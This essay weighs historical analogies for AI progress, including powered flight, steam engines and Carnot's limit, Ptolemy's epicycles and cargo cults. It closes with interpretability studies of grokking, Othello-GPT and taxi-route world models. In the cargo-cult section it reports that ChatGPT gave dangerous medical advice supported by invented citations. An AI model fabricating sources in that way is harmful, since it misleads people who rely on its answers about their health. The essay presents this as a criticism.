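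Much of the missing theory came soon afterwards. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Zhukovsky in 1906 connected lift with circulation, which measures the tendency of air to flow faster over the top of a wing than underneath. The lift on each metre of wing equals the density of the air times the flight speed times the circulation. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl described the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface, which helped to explain drag. By the end of the First World War, when factories had already built many thousands of aeroplanes, he also had a theory of wings of limited length, which explained much of why wings with different proportions perform differently.

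This history bears on a well-known remark by the physicist David Deutsch. In 2012 he wrote that people who hope to build artificial general intelligence before they understand "in detail" how it works might as well hope that a skyscraper will take off once it has enough floors. But he argues in an abridged version of his essay (Oxford Martin School, 2012) that the laws of physics allow a suitable program to do anything a brain does. He thinks that people are special because they create new explanations by guessing and criticising, and that nobody knows how to program this. He says that a single idea may be all that is missing, but that it will have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

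If "in detail" means a complete theory, the Wrights are a counterexample to Deutsch's claim, and so is evolution, which produced birds without understanding anything. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the Wrights knew which quantities mattered and how to measure them, and would probably have failed without that knowledge.

The skyscraper is a poor analogy for a neural network. Training changes a network in ways that improve its performance on whatever task the developers score, whereas nobody tests skyscrapers for flight and keeps the changes that bring them closer to it. Deutsch would say that no such score can lead to the creation of explanations, but that claim needs a separate argument, which the analogy doesn't provide.

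### Did engines decide when flight arrived?

In his essay, Kokotajlo imagines a debate in the late 1800s. One side says that flying machines will arrive soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The other points to what nobody yet understands about birds, such as how they soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio had been the main constraint, and then had a research assistant collect figures on historical engines. The ratio rose steadily and reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that engine progress determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, though insight and experiment determined who flew first.

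He uses this against a common argument that powerful AI must be far away because the brain has some important property that we don't know how to build and that took evolution a long time to produce. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have produced an intricate and efficient brain even if a simple network ten times larger could do the same work. A larger brain would need more energy and make birth harder, so evolution would have favoured savings that an engineer could ignore. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and can't take off from a branch, but they are still useful. Anyone who thinks a missing property matters, such as the ability to learn from little data, therefore has to show that AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon. This weakens Benson-Tilsen's argument from the many ideas that evolution found, because some of those ideas may be savings of this kind, though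 Kokotajlo's reply doesn't show which ones.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, is the obvious test of Kokotajlo's history, because he had a much better engine than the Wrights and failed. His unpiloted steam-driven models had flown well in 1896. The Linda Hall Library reports flights of 3,300 and nearly 4,700 feet. With about $50,000 of public money, Langley then built the Aerodrome, a version that could carry a person. Its petrol engine produced 53 horsepower and weighed 125 pounds, according to *The Aerodrome* by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force.

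| | Langley's Aerodrome | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 53 horsepower | about 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | 125 pounds | about 180 pounds |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 2.4 pounds | about 15 pounds |
| Whole machine with pilot | 750 pounds | about 750 pounds |

Langley's engine gave roughly six times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, and the two aircraft weighed about the same. On 7 October and 8 December 1903, his assistant Charles Manly tried to take off in Langley's Aerodrome from a houseboat on the Potomac River, and both times it fell into the water. The Wrights flew nine days after the second attempt.

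It isn't certain why Langley's Aerodrome crashed. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* reports that the machine caught on its launcher both times. If so, the crashes are weak evidence of how it would have flown. But it also had no roll control, as On Verticality's *Samuel Langley’s Aerodrome* points out. All-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* adds that Langley concentrated on the engine, and that the small models' structure and controls didn't suit a full-sized machine. Doubling every length of an aircraft makes its wing area four times as large and its weight eight times as large, so a frame strong enough in a model can be too weak in an enlarged copy.

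The aviation pioneer Glenn Curtiss got Langley's Aerodrome to make short hops in 1914, which people cited for years as proof that the design could have flown. The Smithsonian revealed in 1942 that Curtiss had modified the machine extensively, according to WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012).

Kokotajlo explicitly denies that a bigger engine will make a bad design work, so Langley's failure doesn't refute him. He claims only that more power makes it easier to find a working design, and events in Europe fit that claim quite well. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in a crude machine that looked like a set of box kites and had an engine of about 50 horsepower. So even without the Wrights, somebody would probably have left the ground within a few years.

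Still, a more powerful engine doesn't by itself make a craft controllable, as Kokotajlo's own example shows. He describes a simple craft that anyone could fly given engines a hundred times more powerful, with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady a craft that hangs from rotors.

The step from engines to AI is harder to justify. Kokotajlo suggests that the equivalents of engine power are a network's size, compared with a human brain, and the length of its training, compared with a human lifetime. He acknowledges that the essay gives no reason for choosing them and that a single precedent is weak evidence. Mechanics shows that an aircraft needs a certain amount of power to stay up, but nobody has derived a similar requirement for intelligence.

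### Pigeons, eagles and cuckoos

In their standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig criticize the Turing test as a goal for AI. They point out that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. They add that people achieved artificial flight when they stopped imitating birds and began to use wind tunnels and learn aerodynamics.

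The comparison with flight is awkward for language models. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people write, so its target is imitation, like that of a machine built to fly exactly as a pigeon does. But the network only has to match people's behaviour, and its developers accept any mechanism that does so, without copying the human brain. Russell and Norvig's remark supports leaving the mechanism open, but it also supports the sceptics' view that imitation is a poor route to understanding.

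Alexey Guzey's *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* satirizes people who judge AI by what it can't do. Guzey writes that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed rival eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does soon after hatching. He concludes that messenger pigeons' jobs are safe, and that if planes do improve, the pigeons can retrain as supervisors of plane routes. Guzey wrote parts of the piece with the language model GPT-3 and warns that it may contain errors. One error is the claim that birds flap at most three times a second, since a hummingbird flaps dozens of times a second.

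The joke works because aircraft changed war and trade without doing most of what birds do. It is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that an AI system can't matter much because it fails at some task humans find easy. It is less effective against doubts about general intelligence. Nobody expected aircraft to do everything birds do, but some people do expect AI to replace workers in every job. Anyone who predicts this has to account for the tasks AI systems fail at.

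### Aeroplanes and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares deep learning to the engines that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, and to look primitive and dangerous in hindsight, as an aeroplane from 1910 does now. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A hundred years of improving aeroplanes wouldn't get us there, because the trip needs rockets, which rely on different principles.

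The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used an older version of this image in 1965. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the final goal, and he replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the Moon. In chess, one of his examples, he thought that programs couldn't prune the enormous number of possible moves without missing good ones, and that human players instead noticed promising areas of the board in a way that digital computers couldn't match. Programs later beat the best human players. Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee reaching the final goal, but he overestimated how hard chess would be for programs.

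We know that aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings need air to push against and their engines need its oxygen, and there is almost no air above a certain height. Brooks doesn't name a comparable limit for neural networks. He admits that he held his belief before he looked for an analogy, and that nobody knows how to build human-level intelligence. If nobody knows how to build it, it is hard to see how he can be sure that neural networks can't reach it.

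Brooks's best point is about how much we don't know. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and he thinks today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. The speed needed for orbit would also double, which for a simple rocket squares the ratio between its mass with fuel and its mass without. A rocket that had to be 90% fuel (a ratio of 10 to 1) would have to be 99% fuel (100 to 1). Brooks says nobody two hundred years ago could have shown whether chemical rockets would be enough to reach the Moon. Today's researchers may be equally unable to judge how hard human-level AI is. If so, confident pessimism is as hard to defend as confident optimism.

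One reader objected that there is almost nothing between the Earth and the Moon, while there are many useful stages between current AI and a human mind. Systems that reach some of those stages can also help people build later ones.

### The air-speed record

Flight does offer one good example of a performance limit. In April 1939 a German propeller aircraft set a world speed record of 755 kilometres per hour. Decades of further work have raised the record for piston-engined aircraft only to about 850.

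The main trouble is at the tips of the propeller, which move through the air faster than the aircraft does because they travel forwards and round at the same time. The tips of a propeller three metres across, turning 1,400 times a minute, go round at 220 metres per second. If the aircraft flies at 200 metres per second, the tips move through the air at √(220² + 200²), or about 297 metres per second. In the cold air at high altitude, that is slightly more than the speed of sound, although the aircraft is only at about two thirds of it. Shock waves then form on the blades, drag rises steeply, and the propeller turns less and less of the engine's power into thrust.

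A turbojet can avoid this problem, but a larger propeller engine can't. The turbojet's intake slows the air before it reaches the blades inside. The engine then compresses the air, burns fuel in it and shoots it out of the back. Thrust is roughly the mass of air passing through each second times the difference between the exhaust speed and the flight speed. A turbojet moves less air than a propeller but speeds it up much more, so it still produces thrust when the aircraft is flying very fast. The first turbojet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after the propeller record. By November 1945 a jet held the official speed record, at 975 kilometres per hour.

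Jets have a limit as well, because air heats up when the intake slows it. At 3.3 times the speed of sound, air that starts at −56 °C reaches more than 400 °C before the engine has compressed it or burned any fuel, and the metal parts can withstand only limited further heating. An American SR-71 spy plane flew at about that speed in July 1976 and set the present record of 3,530 kilometres per hour. Part of the air bypassed the core of its engines, so they worked partly as ramjets, in which the aircraft's own motion compresses the air.

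Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, attributes the record to a series of technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. He thinks the record has stood so long because the last technology reached its limit and there was too little economic or political will to develop another. The lack of will seems to be the more important reason. The X-15, an American rocket plane, had already carried a pilot at more than twice the SR-71's speed in 1967, but it didn't count for this record because it used a rocket engine and was launched in midair from a bomber. Satellites later took over much of the spying that had justified fast aircraft, and few passengers would pay for the fuel that such speeds require.

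Propellers, then, came close to a ceiling on speed, while the record since 1976 is a plateau. Both look flat on a chart of top speeds, so telling them apart requires knowing how the machines work and why people stopped building faster ones. Engineers could explain the propeller's limit from the speed of sound, and from that explanation they also knew what a replacement had to avoid. Critics who predict a ceiling for deep learning have so far offered no explanation as specific.

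### Copying a form and searching for a function

Flight shows that a machine doesn't always have to work the way nature does, and that its builders don't always need a complete theory first. But this one example doesn't show how likely the same outcome is for intelligence. Flight may have been the easier problem, since it evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas humanlike intelligence seems to have evolved only once. Flight was also easier to define. The Wrights could weigh a glider and measure its lift, and anyone could see whether it had left the ground.

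The makers of ornithopters also chose a form, the flapping wing, and hoped that flight would follow, whereas developers of neural networks choose a score and use training to search for parameters that improve it. Russell has suggested a closer comparison, an aviation industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. If regulators asked how safe the birds were, the breeders would have no good answer because they wouldn't know how the birds worked, even though the birds would fly. In the terms used earlier, the builder claim would be true and the system claim false.

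Breeding has one great advantage over pretraining, because a bird that only looks as if it can fly will fall. Pretraining has no such test, though reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides one in fields such as mathematics and programming.

A test flight shows only whether the aircraft being flown works. Langley's model aircraft flew, but his full-sized machine did not. Similarly, the five-column shortcut for addition passes any test limited to numbers of five digits or fewer.

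## What do other technologies and sciences show?

People arguing about AI also draw on steam engines, Ptolemy's astronomy and a story about imitation airstrips. Steam engines bear mainly on the builder claim, because engineers made them work long before anyone could explain their efficiency. Ptolemy's model and the airstrips bear on the system claim.

### Steam engines and Carnot's limit

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712 to pump water. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down. This pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end worked the pump. *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam* (Carr, 2011) reports that builders had made more than a thousand such engines by 1800.

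The engines wasted almost all their fuel. Engineers rated them by how many pounds of water they raised one foot per bushel of coal. Carr converts these ratings into efficiencies by assuming that a bushel weighed 84 pounds and that the coal held as much energy per pound as average British coal does now.

| Engine | Pounds of water raised one foot per bushel | Share of the coal's energy put to use |
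|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average of fifteen | 5.59 million | 0.8% |
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1774 | 9.45 million | 1.4% |
| James Watt's engine, 1792 | 33 million | 4.7% |

Newcomen's steam engine was the best available for 60 years, according to Michigan State University. Smeaton studied the width of its cylinder, the stroke of its piston and the pressure. While repairing a model of the engine, Watt found that its jet of cold water chilled the whole cylinder at every stroke, so much of the next steam was wasted reheating the metal. In 1765 he designed a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which let the cylinder stay hot.

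These builders did know some science. Carr notes that earlier experimenters had shown that air has weight and that condensing steam can leave a vacuum. But nobody had a general account of how heat produces work, so nobody could say how good an engine might become. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up that question in 1824 in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, where he complained that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance".

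Every heat engine takes heat from something hot and passes heat to something cold. Carnot imagined an ideal engine in which heat never flows from a hotter body to a colder one without doing work. Such an engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of that work could run the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot side, with some work left over. Repeating this would produce unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot rejected as impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, and this limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol vapour.

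Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that drives an engine as falling water drives a mill, with none of it used up. That was wrong, because an engine turns some of the heat into work. He had found a real limit with a mistaken theory of heat, and he didn't know exactly how it varied with temperature. By the account in *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), the science and the trial-and-error improvement of engines met only in the 1850s. Rudolf Clausius used Carnot's principle to define entropy, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains. In its modern form, the limit is:

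maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. For steam at 100 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Watt's 4.7%, which also includes losses in the furnace and the pump, was well below the limit, but no improvement to the cylinder could have taken his engine past it. Hotter steam raises the limit. At 550 °C it is 1 − 293/823, or about 64%, and modern steam power stations turn more than 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity.

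The builder claim was therefore true of steam engines for more than a century, and in that time they became about six times as efficient. Ignorance of thermodynamics probably slowed the work, but it didn't determine how efficient the engines could become, because Carnot's limit applied to Newcomen just as it applies to engineers who know thermodynamics. Sceptics about AI expect a missing principle to cause a limit, whereas the limit on steam engines already existed, and engineers learned from the principle what it was and which quantity to change.

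### Ptolemy's circles

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it appears to move westward for some weeks, because the Earth overtakes it as both go round the Sun. In the second century AD, Ptolemy explained this reversal with two circles instead. In his model, the planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a much larger circle with the Earth near its middle. The planet appears to reverse when it is on the inner side of the epicycle, where it moves backwards faster than the centre moves forwards. Astronomers used epicycles to predict the planets' positions for some 1,400 years.

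Combined circles can fit almost anything. If the large circle has radius R and the small one has radius r, and they turn at speeds ω and Ω, the planet's position at time t is:

x = R cos(ωt) + r cos(Ωt)
y = R sin(ωt) + r sin(Ωt)

If the circles have radii of 5 and 1 and turn equally fast in opposite directions, the formulas become x = 6 cos(ωt) and y = 4 sin(ωt), which describe an oval 12 units long and 8 wide. If both radii are 1, y is always zero and the planet moves back and forth along a straight line. Enough circles of the right sizes and speeds can trace a square, a signature or any other continuous path that repeats, as closely as you like. A close fit therefore reveals very little about why a planet moves as it does.

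Ptolemy used one epicycle for Mars. The popular story that astronomers kept adding circles whenever errors appeared is mostly legend. The Mars epicycle corresponds to the Earth's own orbit, and because Ptolemy fitted each planet separately, his system contained that orbit several times without identifying it as the Earth's.

Johannes Kepler first tried to fit the orbit of Mars with circles. He gave up his best attempt because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. In 1609 he announced that Mars follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The ellipse is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, so a circle is nearly the right shape. Kepler later found that the square of any planet's year, in Earth years, equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. Mars is 1.524 units from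 the Sun, and its year is 1.88 Earth years, which is the square root of 1.524³.

Isaac Newton's law of gravity (1687) covered far more than planets. Under this law, the force weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be about 3,600 times smaller, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared (9.8/3,600). This matches the Moon's orbit. Astronomers using epicycles could have accounted for Uranus's unexpected motion by adding another circle. Urbain Le Verrier instead used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet must be pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

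In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan says that AI seems stuck at Ptolemy's stage, improving its fit without reaching a law like Newton's. A large enough neural network can approximate a very broad range of functions, much as enough of Ptolemy's circles can approximate any repeating path. But those functions include the correct ones, so this flexibility doesn't show that AI systems fail to capture underlying principles. Adding circles together can never produce a law of gravity, whereas a network computes in many steps and could in principle apply one. Experiments are needed to tell whether networks trained on planetary orbits actually find the law.

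Networks also differ from epicycles in how they behave as they grow. Fitting more circles to a short stretch of a planet's path usually makes predictions beyond that stretch worse, but larger networks tend to do better on new data. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that this contradicts the classical expectation in statistics. It may be partly because training often finds simple functions before complicated ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence for this tendency in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but say that researchers have described it precisely only in very specific settings.

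Krishnan concedes another difference, that AI has a great many laws to discover rather than one. If so, even a correct account of language might need a huge number of parameters, and size alone wouldn't be a sign of error. Newton's law also has limits. It gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory was needed to correct it. Strictly speaking, Newton's law is a rule of thumb that works over an enormous range, so it is often better to ask how widely a system's rule works than whether the system has captured the principle.

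### Imitation airstrips

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman described Pacific islanders who had seen aircraft bring supplies during the Second World War and afterwards built imitation runways and control towers, but no planes came. Anthropologists consider this account a caricature of a varied set of religious and political movements. Feynman used it to criticise what he called "cargo cult science", research that has the outward form of science but lacks its honesty about possible errors.

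In *Cargo Cult AI*, published in the magazine ACM Queue in 2023, the physicist Edlyn Levine applies the image of a cargo cult to language models. She argues that the models show many signs of intelligence but lack scientific reasoning, which involves asking why something happens and testing the answer. She expects that a network trained on Brahe's observations would predict where the known planets appear from Earth, but would be no use for other planetary systems and would never ask why planets move.

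She also uses a puzzle about whether you can work out a drum's shape from its sound. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that you sometimes can't, because drums of different shapes can make the same sound. She argues that a network trained on recordings would name a shape anyway, while a mathematician who studied the equations could discover that the question has no single answer. Like Gold's theorem, though, this result applies to people as much as to networks. Her broader claim that AI can't reason abstractly dates from the time of GPT-4, and Nguyen now credits AI systems with solving research-level mathematics problems.

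Some of Levine's examples fit Feynman's image well. In January 2023 someone asked ChatGPT whether patients with a giant hemangioma, a benign tumour of blood vessels, could take drugs that prevent clotting. It gave dangerous advice and supported it with invented citations. These are much like the imitation control tower, because they have the form of citations but refer to no real papers. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to associate the disease with a metal token that staff placed on patients before the scan.

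The image doesn't fit language models in general, though, because the airstrips never brought a plane, whereas the models do write working programs and translate documents. A correct translation is useful whatever produced it, while an airstrip is useless unless someone far away sends a plane. The islanders also lacked the feedback that training provides, because nothing they did to a runway affected whether supplies were sent. Levine herself thinks AI can greatly benefit doctors who check its output.

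### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison has to separate what the builders understand from what the system captures. Newcomen built steam engines without knowing thermodynamics, but the engines still obeyed its laws, so they don't show that a network can work without an underlying principle. Ptolemy's model of the planets lacked the law of gravity, but that doesn't show that people who don't understand their networks must build networks that also lack the underlying principles.

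The comparison must also match AI in the respect the argument depends on. The airstrips never worked, so anyone who uses them to predict that AI will fail has to explain why they are comparable to systems that already work. To use the epicycle comparison, a critic has to show that a network's predictions break down on new cases, because a large number of parameters doesn't prove that they will.

If the comparison is meant to show that AI has a ceiling, it should identify what sets that ceiling, as Carnot did when he showed that temperature limits the efficiency of heat engines. Learning theory has a general limit, the no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues cite. Under this theorem, no single way of learning can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so a learner can succeed only where the data has some structure that suits it. But this applies to brains too, and it doesn't show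 that networks are limited to below human level.

Hindsight also makes it easy to pick whichever example, Watt or Ptolemy, supports a conclusion we have already reached. An astronomer in 1500 had good predictions but no easy way to tell that Ptolemy's mechanism was wrong.

### AI's engineering and its science

In 2017 Ali Rahimi used a prize lecture to compare machine learning to alchemy, because its practitioners relied on methods they couldn't explain. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He said the complaint was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought it dangerous, because a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results.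 In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that he wanted simple experiments and theorems that would help people share what they had learned, not mathematics for its own sake.

LeCun's current doubts about language models are consistent with this, since he objects to what the models learn, not to building them before the theory is complete. But his account of history is too simple, because physicists understood nuclear chain reactions before they built a reactor in 1942. Nguyen makes the opposite generalisation, that reliable technology typically comes from theory, but the steam engine doesn't fit that pattern well.

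Nguyen argues that in AI, testing substitutes for understanding. Developers measure a system on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and use the results to improve it. Medicine can't work this way, because doctors can't ethically try thousands of variations on patients. Benchmark testing produces rapid progress without a theory, but developers can't predict when a network will fail. They have no reliable test for whether an input is too different from the training data, and changes to an image too small for people to see can make a network confidently misclassify it.

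Simon and colleagues agree that theory plays little part in everyday practice, but they think a science of deep learning is emerging. For example, theory now helps developers choose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network. Developers can find a good value on a small network and use it on a much larger one. Simon and colleagues also compare scaling laws, the formulas for how loss falls as models, data and computation grow, to laws such as Kepler's, which were accurate before anyone could explain them. Nobody can yet reliably calculate a scaling law's exponents from a description of the data and the network.

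Sceptics point out that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the most successful networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Researchers also have an advantage that Newcomen lacked, because they can record every parameter at every step of training. But the parameters are hard to understand because there are so many and they interact in complicated ways.

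The gap between engineering and theory matters for safety, even though it isn't evidence of a limit on what AI can achieve. Nguyen thinks benchmarks may be enough to drive progress towards general intelligence, but not to establish that a powerful system will keep to its intended goals in untested conditions. Early steam power had a similar problem. Carr writes that Thomas Savery, who patented a steam pump in 1698, ran soldered copper boilers at eight to ten times atmospheric pressure, reportedly without a relief valve. A day of successful pumping showed that a boiler could withstand that day's pressure, but not how much more pressure would burst it.

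## Do neural networks find the rule when the rule is known?

Nobody can state the principle behind human writing, so nobody can check whether a language model has captured it. Researchers can run this check in small artificial worlds where they know the rule. They train a network on examples alone, then look inside it or change its task, and compare the results with the rule. Some networks have learned the rule, while others score almost perfectly without learning it.

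### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap round at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

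After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100% at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing by then. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. If *k* is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, and if *k* is 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

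cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the circle. The wrapping needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

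Adding 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.87, and the answer 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

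With 113 numbers in order round the circle, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, which is a very small gap. The network widens the gap by using five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they kept those frequencies and deleted all the others, its loss fell by 70%. They also found that the method began to form soon after the network had memorised the sums, and was largely in place by about 9,400 passes, before the test results jumped. The jump came as *weight decay* removed what the network had memorised. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps shrinking a network's parameters unless they help to reduce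 the loss.

Every network in the study that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities and the same late jump in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can solve the task without these identities.

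The task is tiny, with one rule and 12,769 cases, and the network could never add 113 to anything because it has no symbol for 113. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits on much harder tasks. So we can learn little from the experiment about how a large language model does arithmetic. But it does show that a network can get from examples to the rule behind them, because this one replaced a memorised list with a method that is right for every case of the task.

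### Reading the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the legal moves from a list of earlier ones requires keeping track of which colour, if any, is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on such lists. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal. It might have relied on surface patterns in the lists, or it might have been keeping track of the board.

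To find out, they used a *probe*. A network computes numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. A probe is a small model that researchers train to recover some fact from the activations, such as whether a square holds a black disc. They then test the probe on games it hasn't seen. If the probe works on a trained network but not on one with random parameters, training must have put the information there.

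Li and colleagues could read the board accurately with a non-linear probe, but not with a linear one, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations. The non-linear probe might therefore have been computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A white disc is "mine" on White's turns and "yours" on Black's, so a weighted sum that detects white discs on one turn detects black ones on the next. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

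A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that a disc on the internal board changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got the same control just by adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the original discovery to finding a grid of two sorts of seeds that exactly matches your current game. In that comparison, the edit is like moving one seed and hearing a different move called out.

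This is strong evidence that the network represents the board internally and uses that representation, but weaker evidence about how it computes the board. A 2024 analysis by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and colleagues found that the computation looked like a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover some situations. Such rules could give the right board in ordinary games but the wrong one in unusual positions.

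The Othello experiments show that a network can use a correct internal board, but not that it could work out another game by itself. Benson-Tilsen's doubts are mostly about that second ability. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both answer every question about the map correctly. When both receive a full report of the connections between six places somewhere else, one draws a new map, and the other can only go on using the old one. No questions about the first map would have revealed this difference.

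### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Making legal moves is poor evidence that a network has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet it contains no information about the board.

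Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The network should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations.

They applied these tests to a network that gives directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed the shortest route for each on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained the network on 2.9 million examples, each with a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". It did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all the next turns it predicted were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination,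 the network allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by such a network's directions. They used a network trained on random walks through the city, which had done better on the stricter tests. Their drawing program kept to real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the directions required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. When the researchers added random errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the program drew a far more accurate map, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets.

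Then the researchers added detours. At each turn there was some chance that they would replace the network's choice with another legal turn, and the network had to find its way from there. They did the same with two versions of Othello-GPT, replacing moves with other legal ones. The table gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid to the end.

| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% |
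|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi: random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello: tournament games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello: synthetic games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

A route in the first row averages about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of routes would have none. About two thirds succeeded, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

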